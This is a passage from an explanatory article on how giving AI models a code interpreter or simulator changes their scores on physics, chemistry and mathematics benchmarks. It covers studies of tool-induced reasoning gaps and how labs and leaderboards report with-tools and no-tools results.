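These scores date from 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, hosts the public CritPt leaderboard, and Epoch AI takes its CritPt scores from there. To compare a newer entry with GPT-5, a reader needs to know whether the newer model had tools, because a score of 12% would be about twice GPT-5's score without tools but only slightly above its score with code.

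The public example is a problem that GPT-5 could solve only with code. A quantum computer stores the information of two qubits (quantum bits) in four qubits so that it can detect some errors. Each two-qubit gate, an operation on a pair of qubits, fails with probability p. The solver has to find how close the final state is to the intended one.

The circuit in the first checkpoint has two of these gates. In the standard error model, a gate either works or fails in one of 15 ways, so there are 16², or 256, combinations. A physicist can count these by hand, because 12 of the 15 errors at each gate are harmful and the answer is (1 − 12p/15)². GPT-5 got this right in all five runs, with or without code. A physicist who reviewed its solutions noted that the programs it wrote for this part were unnecessary.

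The circuit in the last checkpoint has five two-qubit gates and an extra qubit that flags errors. There are 16⁵ combinations, or about a million, and an error at one gate can spread through the gates that follow. The physics is much the same as before, but there are far more combinations to count. GPT-5 attempted this checkpoint ten times in each set-up, five times with the correct earlier answers and five without. It got none right without tools and nine right with code.

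### A geochemistry simulator

PHREEQC is a program that calculates how dissolved substances, minerals and gases react in water. In PHREEQC-MCQ-200, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a model can use it to answer 200 four-option questions based on 21 scenarios. The model writes an input file describing the water and the reactions, runs PHREEQC, and looks up a value such as the pH in its output. Unlike ordinary Python, PHREEQC already contains the equations and a database of chemical constants.

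In October 2026 the same group rechecked all 200 questions and dropped 42, including 17 whose answers were numerically unstable and 9 that left out units (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026, *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*). The table shows the scores on the other 158. The no-tools column gives the better score from two prompts, one asking for just a letter and one asking for step-by-step reasoning.

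| Model | No tools | Simulator, report shown | Simulator, report in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.0% | 88.0% | 87.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.2% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.2% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9% | 65.8% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 67.7% | 57.0% |

When the harness showed the report in the conversation, the gains ranged from 27 to 45 points, partly because the questions are nearly impossible to answer without the simulator. The wrong options typically differ from the right one only in the last digit, so estimating doesn't help. Choosing the same letter every time can score 32.9%. On the original 200 questions, step-by-step reasoning raised or lowered the no-tools scores by at most 8 points. But the Claude agents ran without extended thinking and the GPT agents ran at default settings, so the result may not hold for a model that reasons at length.

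Zhang and colleagues stress that every model also lost some questions that it had answered correctly without tools, and they attribute these losses to the way each model uses the simulator. Lucky guesses can explain most of them. GPT-5.2 answered 55 of the original 200 questions correctly without tools, and with the report shown it scored 61.5% overall. If its 55 right answers were guesses, it should get about 61.5% of those questions right with the simulator too and lose the other 21. It lost exactly 21. The same calculation works for the other models:

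| Model | Right without tools | Gained | Lost | Expected losses if the right answers were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 95 | 13 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 104 | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 106 | 20 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 89 | 21 | 21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 75 | 26 | 28 |

Altogether, the models lost 91 questions when given code execution, close to the 92 that guessing predicts. Guessing also explains why different models lost different questions. All five gains, however, are far beyond chance by McNemar's test. Losses would be more worrying on a test with open answers, which are much harder to guess.

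A sixth model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 40.5% without tools but only 23.5% with the simulator when the harness saved the report to a file. It gave no valid answer in 150 of those 200 trials, mostly because it used up its 24 steps. When the harness showed the report in the conversation instead, the model scored 47.0%.

### How the output reaches the model

A PHREEQC report can exceed 800,000 characters, and the harness delivered it to the model in one of two ways. One set-up pasted the report into the conversation, leaving out the middle if it was very long. The other saved the report to a file and returned a table of contents, and the model opened selected parts. Over repeated runs, accuracy was lower with the saved report than with the pasted one by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 points for GPT-5.2, although the second drop is not significant after correction for five comparisons.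 The difference was less than a point for GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models.

A follow-up showed that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 often never opened the long report, which the researchers had first thought the models had trouble navigating. With the saved report, the three GPT models left it unread in 42% to 60% of trials and usually relied on a second file of selected values that they had asked the simulator to write. That file contains the same results with more digits. In one question, the report gives a pH of 2.751, the correct option, while the second file gives 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the last digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750, which was also an option. GPT-5.2 made this mistake in 26 of the 35 trials where it was possible, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of 35.

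To confirm that the way the report was delivered caused the lower scores, Zhang and colleagues took GPT-5.2's trials on 131 questions, stopped each one after the first successful simulation, and continued it both with the report shown and with the table of contents shown instead. From the same simulations, GPT-5.2 scored 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents. Telling the models to round correctly did not consistently improve scores. Telling them to take the answer from the report brought GPT-5.2 back to the level it reached with the report shown, and raised GPT-5.4 to 81.6%, about 8 points above its earlier scores.

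The same mistake could occur with Python, which usually prints more digits than a question asks for. But most physics tests wouldn't penalise it. The difference between 2.750 and 2.751 is 0.04%, which is within even a 0.1% tolerance.

### Where the difficulty lies

Code can do the algebra and arithmetic, but the model still has to choose the physical law and read the diagram, so the gain from code should depend on why the model was failing. Xu and colleagues sorted 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers by cause. Claude got 71.9% of the full set wrong without tools, so multiplying each cause's share by 71.9% roughly estimates the points lost to it. The last column is a judgement rather than a finding.

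| Cause | Share of wrong answers | Points lost | Could code fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the physical set-up | 31% | 22 | Seldom |
| Wrong or misapplied law | 25% | 18 | Seldom |
| Algebra | 18% | 13 | Often |
| Unfinished derivation | 13% | 9 | Sometimes |
| Misreading geometry or a diagram | 8% | 6 | Seldom |
| Arithmetic, substitution or units | 6% | 4 | Often |

The published shares add up to 101%, but this hardly affects the estimates. Perfect arithmetic would add only about 4 points to Claude's score on the full set, and perfect algebra about 13 more. So better arithmetic alone is unlikely to explain the 15-point gain with Python, unless numerical errors were much more common in the 400 problems. Better algebra could explain most of the gain, and the extra turns may also have helped.

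These causes overlap. One problem asks for a material's work function, the minimum energy needed to free an electron from it, and the correct answer is 2.90 eV. Claude took the radius of the electrons' path as 18.0 m instead of 18.0 cm, which is a unit error, but the paper presents it as an example of an algebraic error. A radius 100 times too large makes the electrons' energy 10,000 times too large, and the formula then gives a work function of about −6,400 eV. Claude reported 1.3 eV, which is wrong but believable. Running code would not have prevented the unit error, but a program with the same wrong radius would have printed the impossible negative value, and Claude might then have looked for the mistake.

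A model's ability also affects how early it makes a mistake. In their derivations, GPT-4o made its first error at step 1.6 on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 at step 2.5. GPT-4o therefore more often made an error before reaching a calculation worth running in Python, which may be why it gained less even on the problems where it ran code.

The PHREEQC study provides the most direct evidence of where errors occur. Zhang and colleagues reran all 11,007 simulations from the models' logged trials to see whether the right value ever appeared. For questions with numerical answers, they write

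accuracy = p · s · c + unsupported answers

where p is the share of trials in which a simulation produced the right value, s is the share of those in which the model saw it, and c is the share of those in which the model then answered correctly. Unsupported answers are correct ones that the model gave without having seen the value.

With the report shown, GPT-5.2 had p = 65.0%, s = 96.6% and c = 95.3%. In 35 of every 100 trials, none of its simulations produced the right value. In only about 5 more, a simulation produced the right value but the model still failed. With the report in a file, p was similar at 62.5%, but c fell to 82.4%. So even when a computer does the calculation, most of this model's errors come from describing the problem to the computer incorrectly.

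This explanation also fits the small gains on the easiest and hardest problems. Strong models can already do nearly all textbook calculations in text, so code has little to fix. On the hardest problems, in CritPt, GPT-5 seldom wrote a correct program. On the PHREEQC questions, the better models can usually set up the problem but can't do the calculation in text to the required precision.

The data test only parts of this explanation. The PHREEQC study separates errors in setting up a simulation from errors in using its output, but only for one specialised tool. CritPt's public example increases the amount of calculation while keeping the physics similar, but it is a single challenge. PhysElite could test two predictions: that Python helps more with numerical answers than with qualitative ones, and that it helps less in optics, where models most often fail at the first step, than in thermodynamics.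 However, PhysElite reports only the overall gains and does not classify the errors that remained when the models had Python.

Two results are hard to reconcile with the explanation that Claude fails mainly because it misreads problems and picks the wrong laws. If that were true, hints about the solution should help it a great deal. But when Xu and colleagues gave six models written hints, without tools, the answer scores changed by only −0.5 to +0.3 points. Diagrams of intermediate steps added 0.3 to 2.7 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained the least. The hints may have been too vague to help, or set-up errors may matter less than the sample of 100 suggests.

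The other result comes from CritPt, where code added 3.9 points to GPT-5's score when it had the correct answers to earlier checkpoints and 4.7 when it didn't. The gain should have been larger with those answers, because they should help the model write a useful program. A better test would run a model with and without Python, both when it is given the correct equations for each problem and when it isn't. If the explanation is right, Python should add more when the model has the equations.

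## Whether code access weakens the reasoning

A model can score higher with an interpreter without reasoning better, because it may find the right answer by trying cases and never work out why that answer is right.

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) argue that models with access to a tool narrow their reasoning to what the tool can compute. They call this problem tool-induced myopia and argue that it is widespread. Their definition assumes that the model calls the tool correctly and the program runs without errors, so the fault is in what the solution leaves out. Using code to evaluate a determinant or find a root is not myopia if the model also gives the derivation.

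One of their examples concerns a "lame king", a chess piece that can move to any neighbouring square except those in its own column. It starts in the top-left corner of a 7 × 7 board, and the problem is to find the most squares it can visit without repeating one. With tools, o4-mini gave the right answer, 43. But it never wrote out the counting argument that was supposed to rule out a higher number, and for the route it referred to a computer search or a hand-drawn zigzag.

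The missing proof is short. Every move takes the king to a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns have 21 squares, so the king can visit at most 21 squares there and 22 in the odd columns. It can reach that limit by zigzagging down columns 1 and 2, up columns 3 and 4, and down columns 5 and 6, then stepping into column 7.

### The PYMATH test

To measure the effect, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition mathematics problems. They had GPT-5 screen four existing collections and keep the problems for which Python would be useful but not sufficient. They used 1,000 of these for evaluation and the rest for training. Each of seven models attempted every evaluation problem both without tools and with optional access to its developer's code interpreter.

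The study compares the solutions on four measures. Accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct. The judge's preference is the solution GPT-5 picked as the better of the two for each problem, after scoring both for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra. The missing-step rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks. The step score comes from a small model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps to recognise correct ones. The last three measures cover only solutions with a correct final answer.

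| Model | Accuracy, no tools → tools | Judge preferred the no-tools solution | Missing steps, no tools → tools | Step score, no tools → tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 58.6% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 54.4% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 49.0% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 56.0% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 57.5 → 50.2 |
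| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 52.7% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 54.6% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 41.3% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8% → 43.3% | 52.4% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, the models got more answers right with tools, but the judge slightly preferred the solutions they wrote without them. GPT-5 found fewer algebra and arithmetic mistakes in the solutions written with tools but, for nearly every model, more mistakes in logic, assumptions and strategy.

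Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%, while models that don't reason at length before answering ran it less often. For most models, solutions with more tool calls compared less well with the corresponding solutions written without tools, and they left out more of the steps in the reference solutions.

Two of the researchers also read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model, all of which had right answers but scored poorly on the other measures. They found tool-induced myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). This confirms that the behaviour exists, but it is weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary solutions.

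### Two remedies and their costs

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. One was a sentence in the prompt telling the model to treat code and its output only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The other was fine-tuning on pairs of solutions to train the model to favour one in each pair and avoid the other.

| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Missing steps | Preferred to the ordinary tools version | Step score |
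|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6 |
| Tools | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9 |
| Tools and the added sentence | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9 |
| Tools and fine-tuning | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3 |

Adding the sentence lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, erasing most of the 2.4-point gain from tools. Fine-tuning kept the gain and led to fewer missing steps, but both remedies lowered the step score.

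The fine-tuning result is hard to interpret because the training rewarded writing more steps. The researchers made the rejected solution in each pair by having GPT-4.1 rewrite parts of a good one so that it relied on program output and dropped or shortened steps. The model may have learned to explain itself more fully without reasoning any differently.

### How much the PYMATH figures prove

The paper's abstract reports that models without tools win up to 41.5% more often in comparisons of reasoning. That figure comes from GPT-4.1 mini, the most extreme of the seven models, which won 58.6% of comparisons without tools and 41.4% with them. This is a lead of 17 percentage points for the solutions written without tools, while the average lead is less than 5. The judge preferred the solutions written with tools for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which are also the two models whose accuracy improved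 most.

Several of the other preferences could be due to chance. If both answers had to be right for a comparison to count, GPT-4.1 had at most 246 comparisons, and the 95% interval for its 54.4% runs from about 48% to 61%. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 clearly did better without tools, and Claude Opus 4 clearly did better with them. The other four showed no clear difference.

Claude Opus 4 is also a problem for the idea that more code means worse reasoning, since it ran code on almost every problem. Its step score fell by 20 points, the largest drop of any model, but that score is a doubtful guide here because it ranks GPT-5, the most accurate model, last and GPT-4.1 mini first. The researchers note that scorers of this type perform poorly on long, complex solutions.

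The missing-step rate gives the most consistent evidence, since it rose for all seven models. But like milestone coverage, it can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference. Counting only right answers may also distort the rate, because tools let a model solve harder problems. Suppose o4-mini with tools solved the same 451 problems as before, still missing 45.5% of the steps, plus 193 harder ones on which it missed 52.5%. Its overall rate would be 47.6%, the reported figure, even though its solutions to the original 451 problems had not become worse.

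Counting only right answers also leaves out any improvement in the reasoning behind wrong ones. If a model gets one of five steps right without tools and four with them, but its final answer is still wrong, none of the study's process measures record the improvement.

Relying on one language model as judge also adds uncertainty. GPT-5 selected the problems, compared the solutions and was one of the seven models tested. When two researchers checked its selection on a sample of 40 problems, both agreed with 76.2% of its "useful but not sufficient" labels. GPT-5 was also instructed to break ties in favour of clearer reasoning, so a terse solution could lose to a fuller one with at least as many errors.

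The link between more tool calls and weaker reasoning may be due to problem difficulty, since models probably call tools more often on harder problems, which have more steps to miss. Difficulty affects the judge's preference less because the judge compares two solutions to the same problem, but harder problems also leave more room for the solutions to differ. A better test would limit the number of calls in advance instead of letting the model decide.

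### Discovering altered laws of physics

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on physics tasks in *NewtonBench*. They also found that giving a model an interpreter could make its final answers worse, which a difference in writing style can't explain.

NewtonBench alters the equations of twelve known laws, including those for gravity, refraction and radioactive decay, for example by changing a squared term to a cubed one, so a model can't succeed by remembering the textbook law. It has to run simulated experiments, such as choosing two masses and a distance and reading off the force, and then submit an equation. The answer counts as right if the equation has the correct form, whatever its constants.

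There are 108 altered laws, each in three experimental set-ups of increasing complexity, for a total of 324 tasks. Eleven models attempted them four times with and four times without an interpreter:

| Model | Accuracy, no code → code | Change in points | Thousands of tokens, no code → code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.6% → 13.0% | +8.4 | 1.8 → 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3% → 16.1% | +10.8 | 2.9 → 4.8 |
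| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.7% → 12.0% | +2.3 | 1.6 → 2.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 28.6% → 34.3% | +5.7 | 14.0 → 13.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9% → 35.1% | +5.2 | 12.9 → 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.0% → 36.7% | −3.3 | 16.5 → 16.9 |
| o4-mini | 47.5% → 43.3% | −4.2 | 12.3 → 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% → 37.6% | −10.7 | 31.4 → 18.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.5% → 44.7% | −6.8 | 9.9 → 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% → 62.0% | −3.0 | 20.8 → 22.3 |
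| GPT-5 | 72.9% → 69.6% | −3.3 | 19.1 → 18.8 |

The five weakest models improved with code and the six strongest got worse. Zheng and colleagues suggest that code helped the weak models mainly with arithmetic, while the strong ones used it to fit equations to their data and settled too soon on one that fitted well. GPT-4.1 used 45% of its programs for arithmetic and 28% for fitting, while GPT-5 mini used 17% for arithmetic and 69% for fitting.

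A formula can fit the data closely and still be the wrong law. For example, multiplying T₀ by 1 + θ₀²/16 gives a pendulum's period to within 0.1% for swings up to about 40 degrees. A model that tested only those swings might submit that formula and never find the elliptic integral.

In a further experiment with four models, the researchers limited how many times each could use code. Most of the change came when the limit went from zero to one, with the two stronger models getting worse and the two weaker ones improving. Because the researchers set the limit, these changes can't be explained by models running more code on harder tasks.

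The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. Zheng and colleagues counted words that suggest exploring, such as "alternatively", and words that suggest refining an existing idea, such as "confirm". The share of exploring words fell sharply for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was allowed to use code once, but stayed steady for Qwen3-235B. Only these two models had readable reasoning, and the researchers caution in a footnote that the findings are correlational.

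The token counts suggest that the drop in accuracy may have more than one cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 40% fewer tokens with code and lost the most accuracy, which would be expected if running code cut its reasoning short. GPT-5 mini's accuracy also fell, by 6.8 points, but it wrote slightly more tokens with code. GPT-5 lost the most accuracy on the most heavily altered laws in the two simpler set-ups, falling from 83% to 73% and from 65% to 54%. In the most complex set-up, its accuracy on those laws hardly changed.

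Later studies make the explanation less certain. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 on some of the simpler NewtonBench tasks. On laws of medium difficulty, access to a code interpreter cut the average number of measurements from 44.0 to 22.5 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 95.2 to 43.0 for GPT-4.1. Yet GPT-4.1 mini found 4 laws out of 24 instead of 2, and GPT-4.1 found 9 instead of 4. Fewer measurements therefore don't necessarily lead to worse results, though both models are weak and had also gained from code in the original study.

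Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, classified failed attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On NewtonBench, the most common fault was making claims that the model's own data didn't support, rather than exploring too few ideas. But they didn't compare attempts with and without code, so their result doesn't show how code access affects reasoning.

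### When a numerical answer is enough

Replacing a derivation with a computation is often legitimate in physics. Many equations of motion have no solution in elementary functions, so physicists routinely solve them numerically. Whether a model has skipped necessary reasoning depends on what the question asks for.

If the question asks for the period of a pendulum released at 60 degrees, a model can solve it completely by deriving the elliptic integral and evaluating it with SciPy, or by stepping the equation of motion forward in time and checking that a smaller time step gives the same answer. Neither method needs the series expansion, even if the reference solution includes it.

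If the question asks for a proof that larger swings take longer, a table of computed periods is only evidence. The one-line proof is that a larger starting angle gives a larger k, which makes 1/√(1 − k² sin²φ) larger at every φ above zero, so the integral, and so the period, is larger too.

Computation can also be part of a proof. Another problem in PYMATH asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a search, found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and treated this as strong evidence that there were no others.

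A bound on the smallest number, n, completes the argument. The sum of two products always exceeds the third by at least n² − 3n − 18, or (n − 6)(n + 3), which is positive when n is greater than 6, so a program needs to check only six starting values. Gemini had already derived this quadratic but used it only to solve for n. Its search was sound, but its solution didn't rule out larger values of n.

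On some tasks, a tool helps entirely by replacing written reasoning. *MathConstraint* (2026) tests models on combinatorial problems whose answers a program can verify. With Python, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 18.5% to 70.5%, and the paper describes the tools as a substitute for reasoning. How the model found a valid answer doesn't matter much here, because the answer can be checked directly.

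The quality of the written steps did not fall with code access in the two physics and engineering studies that measured it. With Python, Claude Opus 4.6's process score rose in the Olympiad test by Xu and colleagues, and milestone coverage hardly changed in the engineering test by Gull and colleagues. Both studies scored the steps behind wrong answers as well as right ones, so they could record improvements that PYMATH's process measures miss. Both also prompted models to show their working, which may have kept the models from replacing it with program output.

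Studies of how models use code are also mixed. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a model that used code more often to explore, for example by computing small cases and looking for a pattern, than to do precise arithmetic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example of a Qwen3 model running Python to confirm reasoning it had already done.

Models can also rely too little on their tools. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) reports that in 40% to 60% of wrong solutions, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output. In more than half of these conflicts, the model kept its own conclusion.

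There is also evidence that a model can depend completely on code execution. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3 models took one step of a long symbolic task with code, then had to take the next with the interpreter switched off. Their accuracy on that next step was at most 0.4%, about the same as guessing, even though their earlier work was still in the context. The step may have been too long to do in text, so this result doesn't show that code had weakened their reasoning.

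Newer models may balance code and reasoning better than the models from 2025 or earlier used in the PYMATH and NewtonBench tests. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), which covers 100 research-level mathematics questions, reports that the latest models it tested combined the two much better than those it tested earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions without an interpreter and 90 with one, although the run with the interpreter also used a higher reasoning effort setting.

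### Telling weaker reasoning from shorter writing

A step may be missing from a solution because the model never worked it out, or because it did but didn't write it down. The PYMATH measures can't distinguish between these explanations, since they are all based on the written solution. A better experiment would also test what the model can do with its solution.

Each problem would have a follow-up that is easy for a solver who knows why the first answer is right, but impractical to solve by brute force without a computer. For the lame king, the follow-up could use a 101 × 101 board, where the same argument gives 101 × 100 + 1 = 10,101 squares. For the resistor grid described earlier, it could be to find the centre voltage of a 101 × 101 grid. A model that used symmetry on the small grid can answer V/2 immediately, while one that used Python to solve 22 equations still has to find the symmetry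 argument.

1. Give each problem in four versions, with and without an interpreter, and asking either for just the answer or for a full derivation that a reader can check without running code. Use a new session for each.
2. Within the versions with an interpreter, randomly limit the model to one, three or ten calls.
3. After the first answer, disconnect the interpreter and ask the follow-up in the same session. Keep any hidden reasoning in the context, so that the model doesn't lose an argument it has already found.
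4. Ask the follow-up by itself in a new session without tools. If the model nearly always gets it right there, the question is too easy to be useful.
5. Have physicists who don't know which version they are reading grade all the solutions, including those with wrong answers. They should count false steps and missing steps separately.

The two explanations predict different results:

| Measurement | If code access weakens reasoning | If it only shortens the writing |
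|---|---|---|
| Missing steps when the prompt asks for a derivation | Still more with an interpreter | About the same with or without one |
| False steps | More with an interpreter | About the same |
| Right answers to the follow-up | Fewer after using an interpreter | About the same |

Writing out an argument may itself help a model reuse it in the follow-up. If follow-up answers are worse only when the prompt asked for just the answer, the likely cause is the lack of a written argument rather than an inability to reason. If they are also worse when the prompt asked for a full derivation, there is a much stronger case that code access weakens reasoning.

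The closest existing evidence comes from the sentence that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added to GPT-4.1's prompt, but it is inconclusive. The judge preferred the resulting solutions to the ordinary tool-assisted ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but the missing-step rate fell by only half a percentage point. GPT-4.1 may have been unable to supply the missing steps, or it may have written valid derivations that differed from the reference solution.

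## What the difference means for reported capability scores

Most readers see test results as a single percentage in a launch post or on a leaderboard. If the model had no tools, that percentage measures how often it reached the right answer while doing the arithmetic itself. If it had an interpreter, the percentage measures how well the model, interpreter, libraries and harness worked together, and changing any of them can change the score.

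### Model scores and system scores

The harness alone can have a large effect on a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an AI agent has to work out by playing. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. The run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 instead of $26,098.

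OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% next to 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI says in a footnote that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which it considers closer to real use. If Opus 5 ran with the standard harness, Astra's lead is 32.5 points when both models use that harness, rather than 69.7.

No-tools scores are clearly easier to compare across models from different companies because testers have fewer settings to match. Two testers who use the same problems, model version, reasoning effort and token limit should get similar results. The scores also give some idea of how a model will perform when no interpreter is available. Their weakness is that they combine skill at physics with skill at arithmetic that few physicists would do by hand.

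Suppose model A sets up 90% of problems correctly but completes only half of those calculations in text. Model B sets up 50% correctly and completes 90% of them. Both score 45% without tools. With an interpreter that completed every calculation, A would score 90% and B 50%.

There is a strong argument for using the with-tools score as the headline figure. When a computer does the arithmetic, most of the remaining errors are in the physics, so this score may better reflect what the model understands. It is also closer to how physicists work, since those with access to an interpreter have little reason not to use it. But the score predicts performance only in a similar set-up, so a score obtained with SciPy and a generous time limit is a poor guide to how well a product with only a calculator will perform.

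The choice can even change which model comes first. In the TIDE-Bench tests, Li and colleagues used 500 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics questions:

| Model | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | 63.8% | 64.6% |

GPT-5.4 leads by 4.6 points without tools and trails by 4.6 with them. If the four runs are independent, each gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so either could be due to chance. The 9.2-point swing between them has a standard error of 4.3 and is harder to explain by chance.

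Readers choosing a model for physics work should look first at the with-tools score, provided the tester describes the harness and it resembles their own. The no-tools score is safer for ranking models from different companies. Testers can publish both scores by doing one extra run.

### What laboratories and leaderboards publish

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects, including physics. Anthropic regularly reports HLE scores both with and without tools. The figures below come from R&D World (2026), which compiled results from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents; the software company Vellum, which reproduced Anthropic's table from September 2026; and OpenAI's launch post, which gives the score for GPT-6 Astra.

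| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 57.2% | – |

These gains do not measure the value of running code alone, because the model also had web access. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, lists the tools as web search, web page retrieval and code execution. The model could use up to 3 million tokens, and the software condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the benchmark and had another Claude model check every transcript for answers found online. The disclosure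 is fairly detailed, but measuring what Python contributed would require another run with code and no web access.

Vellum points out that Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 score within 1.4 points of each other with tools, and concludes that the larger gap without tools is the informative one. That is true for someone studying the models themselves, but the small gap is more useful to someone who will use them with tools, because it suggests that the three would perform about equally well.

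The table also makes it easy to compare one model's score with tools to another's without them. With tools, Claude Opus 5 scored 63.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, a 6.4-point lead for Opus 5. Comparing Astra's score with the 56.6% that Opus 5 scored without tools would put Astra slightly ahead. Similarly, among the older models, Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points when both have tools and by 8.4 when neither does, but GPT-5.5 with tools beats Opus 4.8 without them by 2.4 points.

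Even when two scores are both measured with tools, the tools may differ. The Claude scores in OpenAI's post match Anthropic's to the decimal, so OpenAI probably copied them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards. A row labelled "with tools" may therefore compare one company's model and harness with another's.

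Some rows have no label for tool use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and marks the row "no tools". The GPT-6 Astra post lists 96.0% on the same benchmark with no such label. Some of the 10.3-point improvement could therefore come from access to tools.

Reported scores should also be labelled with the reasoning effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5.1 at five effort settings. The model's score on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, rose from 58 at the lowest setting to 66 at the highest, and the highest used 11 times as many output tokens. Tools added 4.1 points to the same model's HLE score. The two tests are different, but an effort effect of this size could easily hide a gain from code or be mistaken for one.

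OpenAI reports the highest score across effort levels, which tends to inflate the result slightly. Suppose five effort levels are equally good and each would average 57% on a 200-problem test. The highest of the five scores would exceed 57% by up to 4 points on average, depending on how much the answers vary between runs. On a 2,500-question test, the excess would be about 1 point at most.

Google's models are harder to compare in this way. OpenAI's post has no HLE score for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, Vonk (2026) counts seven of the fourteen rows in Anthropic's November table as missing a score for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. He also notes that the cybersecurity and biology scores in the Fable 5.2 column belong to Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards.

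Independent testers often disclose more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* labels the model "Max, Default Fallback", which gives both the effort level and how questions blocked by the safeguards are handled. The company's coding index also names each model's harness. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Astra in OpenAI's Codex as about equal to Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which makes it clear that the index compares models together with their harnesses.

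Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the hard subset of CritPt v2, a newer version of the research physics test, but does not mention whether the models could run code. Running code nearly doubled GPT-5's score on the original challenges, so this omission makes the new scores harder to compare with older ones.

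### Four false inferences

**A high with-tools score shows skill at arithmetic.** It may show only that the model writes good programs. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, Codestral came fourth of six models when it reasoned in prose and first when Python ran its programs. An ordinary no-tools run is an imperfect test of arithmetic, because the model could also fail by choosing the wrong law. A better trial supplies the formula and the numbers and disconnects every tool. For example, the tester could ask for

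T = 2π√(L/g) · (1 + θ₀²/16)

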